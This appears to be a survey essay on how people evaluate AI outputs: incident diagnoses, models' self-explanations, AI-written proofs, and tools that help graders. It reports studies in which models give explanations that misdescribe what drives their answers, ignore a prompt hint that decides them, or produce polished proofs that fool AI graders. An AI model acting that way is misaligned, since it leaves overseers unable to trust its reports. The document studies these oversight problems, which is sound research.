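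*Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models (2023)* had engineers rate AI-written diagnoses for 50 incidents that they had investigated and resolved themselves within the previous two months. They scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5 for readability and from 1 to 5 for "correctness", which meant whether it was a helpful and relevant suggestion compared with the actual root cause.

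These ratings measure more than perceived quality, because the engineers could compare each suggestion with a known cause. But a suggestion can be helpful and relevant without being correct. For example, a diagnosis that names the right component but the wrong fault might save an engineer some time and get a middling score.

*Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4 (2024)* used the same two measures for 28 incidents, again with the incidents' owners as graders. GPT-4, with examples of past incidents in its prompt, scored 43.5% higher for correctness than a version of GPT-3 trained on the task, but only 8.7% higher for readability. This suggests the engineers weren't simply judging correctness by how well the text read. The paper argues that even a partly correct suggestion, scored 3 out of 5, would be tremendously beneficial. That makes sense for an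 engineer who wants a lead, but an average that includes partial credit can't show how many diagnoses were true.

The graders in both studies already knew the answer, but an engineer dealing with a failure has to decide whether to follow a diagnosis without knowing it. *PACE-LM (2023)* argues that engineers can't tell immediately whether an AI system has found the right cause, because its diagnoses usually look correct. In its example, GPT-4 diagnosed a completely different problem from the real one, which would have led the engineers further from a fix. This warning is plausible and based on experience with such systems, but it is not a measurement of how often engineers accept wrong diagnoses. Measuring that would require engineers to judge diagnoses before they learn the cause.

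Automatic scoring can also give a high score to a diagnosis that misses the cause. *CloudIR-Bench (2026)* describes a case in which a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers, caused file uploads to fail. The AI-written diagnosis correctly said that uploads had failed, but blamed a general problem with a "backend service, API, or database". It still scored well on measures that count the words a diagnosis shares with the correct one. Such diagnoses often have the form "A due to B", where A is the visible problem and B is its cause, so a model can match much of the text by repeating A.

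*Stalled, Biased, and Confused (2026)* takes a stricter approach and compares the cause an AI system gives with the known cause. An AI judge made the final decisions, and the researchers used human annotations only to check the judge's reliability. A method like this can show how often AI systems find the true cause, but not whether an engineer would notice when they don't.

Even a correct diagnosis explains only one failure. If the AI system adds that changes to load balancers generally cause upload failures, the engineers need to know how many such changes caused no upload failures, and how often uploads fail without such a change.

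## Judging a model's explanations of its own behaviour

An engineer can test a diagnosis by undoing the suspected change, but someone who asks an AI model why it gave an answer usually gets only more text. The reason given for that one answer usually applies to other questions too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. If that rule really produced the answer, the model should also answer yes about penguins. The explanation is therefore a general claim about what causes the model's answers, including answers to questions the reader hasn't seen.

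A model's explanation of its own answer can be factually correct but misdescribe how the model behaves. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, it answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it is not. A grader who checked only the facts about Morocco would have passed the explanation.

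### Predicting the next answer

*Simulatability* is how well a person who has read a model's explanation can predict what the model does on new inputs. To measure it, researchers show a reader a question, the model's answer and its explanation. The reader then sees a changed question and predicts the model's answer, which may differ from the correct one. The researchers put the changed question to the model and check whether its answer matches the prediction. Many researchers also collect predictions made without the explanation, because a reader might have guessed correctly anyway.

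Suppose the explanation is "all birds can fly" and the changed questions ask whether sparrows, penguins and ostriches can fly. A reader who trusts the explanation predicts yes for all three. If the model answers yes for sparrows and no for the other two, the reader scores one out of three. The explanation made the model harder to predict, because a reader who never saw it and assumed that the model knows basic facts about birds would have scored three.

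Chen and colleagues leave out test questions that the explanation implies no answer to, such as "Do bats eat insects?" They call the share of correct predictions on the remaining questions the explanation's *precision*. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4.

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02). Rater disagreement can't explain this result, because different people's ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38. The models are old, but the finding is a reason not to use plausibility as a substitute for the prediction test.

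The test suits questions with a few possible answers. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model explains that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can infer that the model's summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the wording.

### More confidence, little more accuracy

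Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, guessed GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and wrote down their reasons. In a second phase, they did this again but could also see GPT-4's explanation.

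In one trial, GPT-4 was asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. It answered no, because Oscars have a different shape, weight and purpose and would probably get damaged. The follow-up question was about Oscars modified to the size, shape and weight of standard pins. This change removes some of GPT-4's reasons but not others, so even a careful reader can't be sure which answer the explanation implies.

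With explanations, mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.634. Guessing at random would give about 0.5. AI models wrote three of the seven sets of follow-up questions, and the other four sets each changed the original question in a particular way:

| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 | −0.02 |
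| Written by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | +0.01 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Reverses an assumption, as with the Oscars | 0.36 | 0.40 | +0.04 |
| Adds background facts | 0.76 | 0.82 | +0.06 |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 0.76 | 0.80 | +0.04 |
| Strengthens or weakens a word such as "all" | 0.82 | 0.84 | +0.02 |

Hong and Roth evaluated 100 questions of each type, so the overall gain amounts to at most about 14 extra correct guesses out of 700. If all the guesses were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than four times in ten. The results are compatible with a modest benefit or none. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations improved people's predictions, but acknowledge that their sample is too small to detect small effects reliably.

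The type of follow-up question affected how well volunteers predicted the model's answers much more than the explanation did. When the follow-up was nearly the same as the original question, volunteers often succeeded by predicting the same answer again. When the follow-up reversed an assumption, they did worse than chance, with or without the explanation. One volunteer noticed that an explanation held only "if all conditions align", but couldn't tell whether GPT-4 would still answer that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 once the conditions changed.

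Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up, but they could also mislead. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, so a volunteer expected GPT-4 to judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's next answer.

The rise in confidence resembles the effect of longer explanations on people's trust in AI answers to factual questions. But the volunteers always saw the explanation in the second phase, so some of the increase may have come from seeing the same questions again. A comparison group that answered twice without explanations would have separated the two effects.

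The volunteers were also a narrow group of university students with good English, mostly frequent users of language models. Only two reported in-depth knowledge of research on explaining AI. The volunteers read explanations only from GPT-4, so the figures don't show how well people can predict current models.

Hong and Roth repeated the test with AI models instead of the volunteers. Explanations raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average, but the model could decline to guess, and each refusal counted as an error. On one set of questions, it guessed 77% of the time without explanations and 92% with them, while the accuracy of its guesses rose only from 86% to 88%. If it had had to guess every time, as the volunteers did, it would probably have got some of the skipped questions right without an explanation, and the gain would have been smaller.

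### Explanations of a network's internal units

Researchers face a similar problem when they explain part of a network instead of one of its answers. A neural network contains many units called neurons, and each produces a number, its *activation*, for every input. To find out what a neuron does, researchers can run thousands of sentences through the network, pick the ones that activate the neuron most strongly, and look for what they have in common. A label such as "this neuron responds to song titles" is then a general claim based on a few extreme examples.

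*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how such a claim can fail, using BERT, an early Google language model. Neuron 221 responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs when tested on the website Quora, to historical events with a date at the start when tested on Wikipedia sentences, and to characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats when tested on novels. Anyone who had looked only at the Quora questions would have found a clear pattern and drawn the wrong conclusion about the neuron.

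Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had selected the sentences. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets that strongly activated a neuron, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. The patterns were therefore mostly real features of the sentences. However, they changed with the source of the text, and neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections.

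Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random combinations of neurons, which nobody would expect to have a special meaning. Both annotators found patterns in 27 of the 33 sets for these combinations, about the same rate as for single neurons. So a clear pattern among the examples that activate a neuron most strongly is weak evidence that the neuron represents that pattern.

This is partly because each collection covers only a narrow range of English. BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations, so the top ten sentences from one collection tend to resemble each other whatever the neuron does. Annotator error may have contributed too. Bolukbasi and colleagues advised researchers to test their explanations on several collections.

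*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows this advice by drawing each set of examples from at least two parts of The Pile, a large and varied collection of text. It also focuses on neurons that help predict a particular next word, which are more likely to behave consistently. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest responses all come from one kind of text.

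A more recent approach applies the prediction test to explanations of a network's internal activity. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave AI predictors lists of words summarising patterns inside a text classifier, then asked them to predict how the classifier would label new texts. This checks the explanation on more than its strongest examples, but a predictor can still succeed without using the explanation.

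One classifier identified people's professions from short biographies. To explain the label "dentist", one method produced the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against it. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, predictors guessed the classifier's answer correctly 71.2% of the time with either method. Poché and colleagues suspect that the predictors mostly worked out the profession for themselves. On several datasets, the predictors scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the names of the possible labels.

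Replacing the labels with codes such as "Class_1" blocks this shortcut but creates another. The best explanation in that version of the test gave only the profession each code stood for, not how the classifier decides. Poché and colleagues recommend including this kind of explanation as a comparison and testing more cases where the classifier makes mistakes.

### What a correct prediction shows

A reader can also predict a model's decisions correctly from an explanation that gives the wrong cause. Suppose a model rejects loan applications from certain postcodes, but its explanation gives low income as the reason. If the low-income applicants in the test are exactly the ones who live in those postcodes, the reader will predict every decision correctly. To expose the error, researchers need to include someone with a high income in one of those postcodes, or someone with a low income elsewhere.

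Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took their test questions mainly from real records, such as two heart patients whose descriptions differ in one or two features. They tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with other AI models as predictors. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, Mayne and colleagues also divided each gain by the largest gain possible:

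(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, a rise from 80% to 86% is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. The 18 models' explanations scored between 11% and 37% on this measure.

To see how much of this came from a model's knowledge of itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with those of models from other families that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the explanation coming from the same model. They attribute the difference to a model's privileged access to information about itself, but it might also arise because a model's explanation reflects its general views on a subject. Those views would help predict its other answers even if they didn't cause the answer being explained.

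*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar result for questions about short passages. Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning raised an AI predictor's accuracy by 24.0 points on Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points on other models' answers. Good reasoning about a passage helps predict the answers of any model that reads the passage correctly.

Some explanations also mislead, even when explanations help on average. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, left all five predictors with the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, so that principle does not account for its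 choices.

Researchers can test a suspected cause more directly by changing it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports an experiment that added a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. The model's answer agreed with the hint 95% of the time, compared with 37% without it. When given the hint, the model still wrote out its reasoning, but in most cases no step had much influence on the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often settle on an answer well before their written reasoning ends, and that the later steps do not change that answer's probability.

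People have trouble telling which earlier sentences a later sentence in an AI's reasoning depends on. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested 80 graduates on AI reasoning about simple arithmetic problems. Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if removed. They were right 29% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

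In a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing an earlier sentence that gave the same distance made no difference, because the model could still read the distance in the original problem. The later sentence depended on the remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When that was removed, the model started planning its next step instead. The experiment measured effects on the next sentence, not on the final answer, so it doesn't show that the participants misunderstood the arithmetic. They could have checked every calculation correctly without knowing which sentences the model depended on.

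## Training and marking rules for human graders

A grader can check every calculation in an AI-written proof and still miss an unjustified step. Training can teach graders to check that each step is justified, and marking rules can require it. Some of these methods have good evidence, but most of it concerns how well students understand proofs or how often graders agree, rather than how many errors graders find.

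### Explaining every line

Students often put little effort into checking an argument. In a 2009 study by Keith Weber, mathematics students rarely spent more than two minutes on one, and some accepted an argument in which they had found a logical flaw. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (2014), Hodds, Alcock and Inglis suspected that many students can reason well enough but don't read thoroughly. They tested a short course in *self-explanation*, the practice of working out for yourself why each line of a text is there and why it follows.

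After each line, the reader tries to identify the main idea and explain the line using earlier lines or what they already know. They also raise a question if anything seems to contradict their current understanding. Before moving on, they ask why the author used the idea and how it connects to the rest of the proof.

The training slides illustrate this with a proof that 3.14 is a rational number because it equals 314/100. A reader who says "OK, I understand the proof sets p = 314 and q = 100" hasn't explained anything, and neither has one who only paraphrases the word "integer". A self-explanation would be that 314 and 100 work because they are integers whose quotient is 3.14, and that 628 and 200 would work too.

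Readers then practise on a proof that the positive numbers have no upper limit. The proof assumes that they all lie between −C and C, states that C + 1 is positive, and declares a contradiction. The reader has to notice that C + 1 is too large to lie in that range.

In the first experiment, 76 mathematics undergraduates spent about 20 minutes either on this training or reading about the history of right-angled triangles. Everyone then commented on a new proof line by line and took a comprehension test. The trained students averaged 18.2 points out of 28 and the others 14.2, a difference of 0.95 standard deviations. The trained students also gave about twice as many explanations, although the number of false ones didn't differ significantly between the groups.

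The second experiment tracked the eye movements of 28 students. Trained students moved between lines more often than untrained ones, even after Hodds and colleagues adjusted for reading time. Mathematicians also move between lines more often than students do.

The third experiment took place in ordinary lectures, with 107 first-year students and a 15-minute booklet. The gain was smaller, at 0.41 standard deviations, but it was still 0.35 on a different proof twenty days later. If the scores followed a normal curve, the average trained student would have beaten about 64% of the untrained ones on the later test. Because the second proof was new to them, the students must have learned a way of reading and not just remembered the text.

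In a study of 199 college students learning statistics, Ryan and Koppenhofer (2022) found that self-explanation helped students learn the concepts but not retain them a semester later. The lecture experiment tested how well students read a new proof, so the two results don't conflict, but this one is a reason not to assume that the benefit of one session lasts.

These results do not show that self-explanation improves proof validation. All the proofs were of true theorems, and Hodds and colleagues never asked the students whether a proof was valid. One test question came close to asking this. The proof in the first experiment shows that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, using the fact that if two numbers leave remainder 1, so does their product. Students had to say whether the same is true of remainder 3, and why the answer prevents the method from working for primes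 that leave remainder 1.

The claim is false, since 3 × 3 = 9 leaves remainder 1. A student who can explain this has found the flaw in the sham proof about primes that 8 of Inglis and Alcock's 18 students accepted. The question directs the student to the relevant step, but someone grading an AI-written proof has to find that step alone.

Panse and colleagues found that people read a proof in much the same way whether they want to understand it or check it, so the training may well help with checking. But a reader who is trying to explain why a line follows might invent a plausible reason even when the line is false. Training for graders should probably also teach them to ask whether the line could be false.

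The training takes little preparation. The booklet, *Self-Explanation Training for Mathematics Students* by Alcock, Hodds and Inglis, has a Creative Commons licence that lets others reuse it, and its content doesn't depend on which proofs the graders will read.

Giving readers a ready-made explanation may not work as well. In *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs* (Roy, Inglis and Alcock, 2017), 28 students read a printed proof and 21 studied the same proof on a screen, with spoken commentary and highlighting. The two groups did about equally well on an immediate test. Two weeks later, scores had fallen by 2.8 points out of 18 in the commentary group and by 1.3 in the print group. In a second study, eye movements suggested that students with the commentary put in less effort when it wasn't playing.

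### Lessons with late counterexamples

Another kind of training targets trust in examples. The school lesson that Stylianides described does this with the problems about grid squares and spots on a circle, followed by the claim that 1141n² + 1 is never a square for any positive whole number n. That claim first fails at

n = 30,693,385,322,765,657,197,397,208.

This is about 3.07 × 10²⁵. A computer that tested a billion values of n every second would need almost a billion years to reach it.

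Yet a reader could know the claim is false without testing any numbers. A counterexample is a solution of x² − 1141n² = 1 in positive whole numbers. Lagrange proved in the eighteenth century that x² − dn² = 1 has such a solution for every positive whole number d that is not a square, and 1141 is not a square because it lies between 33² = 1089 and 34² = 1156.

The circle problem had made the pupils doubt such checks before the teacher revealed this last claim, so the enormous number probably confirmed their doubt.

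This account covers one class and can't show whether the doubt lasted. Some readers may also have little to learn from such a lesson. According to Hodds and colleagues, Stylianides and Stylianides (2009) found in *Facilitating the transition from empirical arguments to proof* that trainee teachers were often aware of the limits of empirical arguments.

A greater concern is that readers who stop trusting examples may trust any argument that looks general. Hodds and colleagues describe a study by Segal in which students became less likely during their first year at university to accept empirical arguments as proofs, but more likely to accept arguments in general notation, whether or not they were valid. That would be a serious problem with AI-written proofs, since OpenAI's o3 rarely argued from sample values in IneqMath but still left logical gaps in most of its solutions.

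The lesson could also lead graders to reject valid proofs by cases. Adding a valid example to the lesson, such as the proof that squares leave remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4, would take a few minutes and show graders that a short list of cases can be complete.

### Marking schemes

A *marking scheme* is a set of written rules for what earns or loses credit in a solution to a given problem. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) used such schemes to build ProofBench, a collection of 435 AI-written solutions to 145 competition problems. Five experts with experience of national olympiads or the Putnam, an American university competition, scored the solutions from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from reference solutions, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable and high-quality.

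One problem concerns a polynomial with real coefficients, no repeated roots, and no root equal to 0. Every divisor of a certain smaller degree, also with real coefficients, has at least one coefficient equal to 0. The task is to prove that the polynomial has a non-real root.

The reference solution is a proof by contradiction. Suppose all the roots are real, and keep only k + 1 of them. Leaving out one root at a time gives k + 1 polynomials of degree k, each with a zero coefficient. The first and last coefficients can't be zero, so only k − 1 places remain, and two of the polynomials must have a zero coefficient in the same place. Leaving out both corresponding roots then gives a polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients, which is impossible if its roots are real and distinct.

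The scheme divides the credit like this:

| What the solution does | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduces the problem to k + 1 roots, or fully proves the case k = 1 | 1 |
| Shows that two of the polynomials have a zero in the same place | 2 |
| Deduces that there are two zeros side by side | 2 |
| Proves that this is impossible | 2 |
| Gives only specific examples | 0 |
| Merely states theorems | 0 |
| Says "without loss of generality" with no justification | 0 |

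Under the marking scheme, a solution that tests ten polynomials and finds that they all fit the claim gets no points, while a proof for k = 1 gets one. In that proof, if r were a real root, x − r would divide the polynomial, but neither coefficient of x − r, 1 or −r, is zero, so there are no real roots. Unlike a list of examples, this proof covers infinitely many polynomials, though only for one value of k.

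A solution with a gap can still score highly under this scheme. It can get 6 points without justifying the reduction to k + 1 roots, and 5 points with a flawed proof of the last step. ProofBench's experts treated scores from 4 to 6 as nearly complete and only 7 as fully correct. Partial credit is useful for comparing AI systems, but a 5 doesn't mean that a solution mostly establishes the claim, because a proof with a flawed last step doesn't establish it at all.

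All the experts in ProofBench had marking schemes, so it can't show how much the schemes helped them. Ma and colleagues tested this with AI graders. On average, o3's scores differed from the experts' by 1.68 points when it was given only the problem and the solution, and by 0.96 when it was also given the reference solution and the scheme. Of the 20 largest disagreements between these two versions of the grader, 80% involved proofs with sophisticated presentation but fundamental errors.

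Part of this improvement came from using the same scheme as the experts. With newly generated schemes, the average difference was 1.16 or 1.20 points, still clearly better than with no scheme or reference solution. A person who is easily impressed by polished writing might benefit similarly from a scheme.

### When a valid proof takes another route

A marking scheme based on one solution can mislead a grader who is marking a different solution. Suppose a scheme for proving the formula for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n awards points for the parts of an induction proof, which are a starting case, an assumption about n and a step to n + 1. The formula can also be proved by writing the numbers in two rows, one of them reversed, and adding the columns. That proof has none of these parts, so a grader who followed the scheme literally would give it no credit even though it is complete.

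Ma and colleagues told their experts to use the scheme as a detailed reference, not a rigid checklist. This works well for a complete proof, which can get 7 points by any route, but an incomplete proof is harder to grade fairly. The experts who reviewed the AI-written schemes complained that partial credit usually followed the official solution. For one problem, the competition's own scheme gave credit for the strength of the bound a student proved, by any method, while the AI-written scheme gave credit for steps in the official solution.

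Their most serious complaint was that many schemes gave points for merely stating a lemma, definition or formula. AI systems often state lemmas without proving them, and some of those lemmas are false. o3 also gave high scores to some solutions whose central claim was false, because they had the sections and lemmas the scheme led it to expect. A human grader ticking off checkpoints could make the same mistake.

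Someone has to write and review a new marking scheme for every problem. Research problems may have no reference solution to base the scheme on, which is one reason First Proof's referees used general verdicts instead.

### Second graders, planted errors and counterexamples

Double grading is common for AI-written proofs. In ProofBench (Ma and colleagues), two experts graded 41% of the solutions, and their scores were within one point 87.5% of the time. Such close agreement is easier to reach when most proofs are bad, and the median score was only 1. The measure also counts a 6 and a 7 as agreement, even though that one point can separate an incomplete proof from a complete one.

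The two experts discussed larger differences between their grades, but discussion can't reveal an error that both missed. They could also consult an AI judgement of each solution, so a mistake in it could have misled both. A second grader roughly doubles the cost, and agreement alone doesn't show how often the graders are wrong.

Organisers could test whether graders catch errors by planting some, such as a missing case or a false lemma, in otherwise sound proofs and mixing these with the others. The set should also include intact proofs, because otherwise a grader who rejects everything would look perfect. Inglis and Alcock's experiment with flawed student arguments resembles this test, but none of the projects that graded AI-written proofs reported running one.

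A grader who misses 14% of planted errors would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20 in a set of 20, so a perfect result on 20 proofs leaves a lot of uncertainty. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% with the same confidence would take a perfect result on about 60. At about 45 minutes per proof, as in QEDBench, 20 proofs would take 15 hours to grade and 60 would take 45. Planting an error by removing a case may also leave a more obvious gap than those AI systems leave themselves, which would make graders look better than they are.

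A third option is to have graders search for counterexamples to the general statements inside a proof. In one ProofBench solution, DeepSeek-R1 claimed that an expression is never negative. The expression is negative for some values, so the whole method fails, but the AI grader treated the claim as missing a justification and gave partial credit. Finding one such value would have shown the grader that the claim was false.

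Some of Weber's mathematicians tested statements by looking for counterexamples without being prompted, and Yopp and colleagues taught a version of this method to thirteen-year-olds. Nobody seems to have tested whether instructing graders to use it helps them find more errors in AI-written proofs. It is quick when small numbers are enough to test a statement, but it can take hours in research mathematics. It also can't show that a true statement is unproved, so a grader who finds no counterexample still needs a reason to accept the step.

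### Asking authors to explain

All these methods leave the work to the grader. Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, argues that people who publish AI-derived results should do more of it by supplying a human-written explanation, the prompts they used, and a formal proof.

One of Boldt's reasons is that AI systems often explain routine steps at length and pass over the new ones, as First Proof's referees complained. A human author could correct this, summarise long calculations and point out connections with other work. He also argues that authors must take full responsibility for what they publish, and that this requires understanding every argument in it.

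Two recent results show what happens without such a rule. In May 2026, an AI system disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A group of experts explained the proof in an accompanying article. In July, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an important problem in algebraic geometry, appeared on social media with no explanation, and other people tried to supply one afterwards. In the second case, the readers did work that Boldt would assign to the author. (They needed the explanation mainly to understand the result, since checking a counterexample is usually much easier than checking a proof of a general claim.)

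Boldt expects authors to object that these requirements are unfair because other mathematicians don't face them. He replies that people who report AI-derived results have already done substantially less work and should face a higher burden of proof. He also wants to protect referees from a flood of quickly generated, low-quality papers. His argument for giving this work to authors is reasonable. If three referees would each spend a day reconstructing a missing step, having one author spend a day on it before submission saves two days of work.

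The explanation could also make a bad proof more convincing. Mathematicians were more likely to call Young's inequality "definitely true" when a description accompanied the picture, and a clear account of a flawed proof might similarly make referees more confident in it. An author could ask an AI system to write the explanation, and a referee might not notice. Boldt doesn't test the proposal, so it's unclear whether referees would find more or fewer errors with such explanations.

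The requirement might help the author more than the referee. To write the explanation, the author has to work out why each step follows, much as students do in self-explanation training, and could find a gap before anyone else reads the proof.

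## Tools that help people check AI reasoning

Unlike training and marking rules, software can change how an explanation is displayed, let readers try a proof on their own numbers, or have a second AI model criticise it. If someone translates a proof into a formal language, a computer can check every step. Most experiments on whether such tools help people have used short questions with one right answer, so they give only indirect evidence about whether the tools help people check general claims.

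### Reasoning in separate steps

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked undergraduates at two American universities to check solutions to school word problems. One problem was to find the area in square feet of a bathroom ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long. The room measures 5 feet by 10 feet, so the answer is 50. The researchers planted nine kinds of error, including wrong calculations, contradictory steps, missing steps and wrong unit conversions, such as a mistake in converting the tile measurements from inches to feet.

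Each student saw ten solutions in the same format, one correct and nine with a different kind of error. Some students read ordinary text. The three interactive formats put a summary of the problem beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour. They showed the reasoning as short blocks of text, as lines of simple code, or as a diagram that linked each quantity to the ones calculated from it. Students who thought a solution was wrong also had to name the faulty step. These are the results for 125 students:

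| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Blocks of text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats beat ordinary text on both measures of accuracy, but none was significantly faster. (Zhou and colleagues give exactly the same test statistic for the overall differences in verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is probably a copying error. The separate comparisons between formats don't depend on it.)

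A student who called every solution wrong would have been right 90% of the time, more often than any of the groups. A format that only made students more suspicious would therefore have raised their scores. The results for identifying the faulty step are more convincing, because a student can't tell which step is wrong from suspicion alone. But with only one correct solution per student, the experiment can't show much about false rejections.

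None of the problems in the experiment involved a general claim. In a longer proof, a diagram might help a grader notice a lemma that no earlier step supports. But in the experiment, an AI model built each display from a solution whose faulty step the researchers already knew. With an unfamiliar proof, the model would have to identify what each step depends on, and it might draw a link that the proof doesn't justify.

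A clearer display can also raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a display for checking the work of an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but their final accuracy hardly changed.

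### Running a proof on an example

*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets readers put their own numbers into a proof. An AI model first translates the theorem and its proof into Lean. When the reader picks a number, the tool shows the values of the expressions in each step of the written proof. The reader can also click on a statement to see which earlier steps it depends on.

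One theorem in the tool is that x² − 1 is not prime for any whole number x above 2. The usual proof factorises x² − 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1), which at x = 5 is 4 × 6 = 24. If the reader moves a slider to x = 2, the tool shows the value 3 and marks the statements that fail. The factorisation still holds, but it is now 1 × 3, and the reader can see that the theorem needs x to be above 2 because a product with 1 as a factor can be prime.

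Running examples can also expose a false step in a proof of a true theorem. The sham proof concludes that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. This is true, so testing it would never reveal a problem, but a reader who tested the proof's claim about prime factors on 9 would find a counterexample.

The tool could also encourage readers to trust examples too much. The slider's colours show where a theorem's conclusion holds, so it is effectively a list of checked cases. For the false claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, it would show forty successes in a row. The worked steps offer more, because a reader who sees the same reason apply to several numbers may recognise a generic example, one whose reasoning applies to every case.

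The experiment gives some evidence that this happened. Sixteen computer science students studied one pair of theorems with the tool and another pair with a written proof and Google's Gemini chatbot. One theorem was that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square. The proof multiplies the outer factors to get n² + 3n and the inner factors to get n² + 3n + 2. If p is the first product, the whole expression is p(p + 2) + 1 = (p + 1)².

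Kambhamettu and colleagues asked students how the theorem could be generalised, and printed answers from two with typical scores. The student who had used the tool was right that the numbers could have a different spacing if the added constant changed as well. For example, 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 = 384, and adding 16 gives 400 = 20². The student who had used the chatbot started from a correct proof of the narrower theorem but generalised it wrongly by keeping the constant at 1. In the same example, that gives 385, which isn't a square.

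Across all the comprehension questions except describing the proof, students averaged 2.59 out of 3 with the tool and 1.67 without it. They did no better with the tool at putting the steps of a proof in order. They tried an average of 10.8 examples each with the tool, but asked the chatbot an average of only 2.8 questions. Many began with numbers that broke the theorem's assumptions, which is more like looking for a counterexample than looking for confirming examples.

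Kambhamettu and colleagues didn't test whether students would notice an error in a proof, and the tool might not reveal one. The tool needs a working Lean proof, but the AI model that writes it doesn't always follow the written argument. For the claim that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n, the written proof used the factors n + 1 and n − 1, but the Lean proof replaced n with 2k + 1. If the written argument had contained a gap, the model might have found a different, valid proof, and the reader would have seen correct numbers next to a step that doesn't follow. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that the formal backing could make errors in the display more believable.

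### AI critics

A second AI model can flag a doubtful step in a solution so that a person can start there. Judges of AI-written competition proofs found lists of possible problems useful, but these models can miss errors or flag correct steps.

For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26. The other three were false alarms about a missing case. The judge had compared the AI's proofs with a more extensive one by Heath, which also deals with cubes, but the statement being proved didn't require that case. A grader who accepted the judge's objection would have rejected a proof that was general enough. Because the judge had reported all 29 errors, they can't show how many others it missed.

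*ProofCouncil* includes an AI critic that reads each draft of a proof, and it made mistakes in both directions. On one problem the critic accepted a solution that human referees later rejected because the cited sources didn't prove a technical claim it relied on. On another it rejected every draft, although the referees passed the solution with minor revisions. The critic's verdicts also depended on whether it had seen earlier drafts. A critic that had seen the earlier drafts of one incomplete solution accepted versions of it seven times, while a critic that read each version without that history rejected them all.

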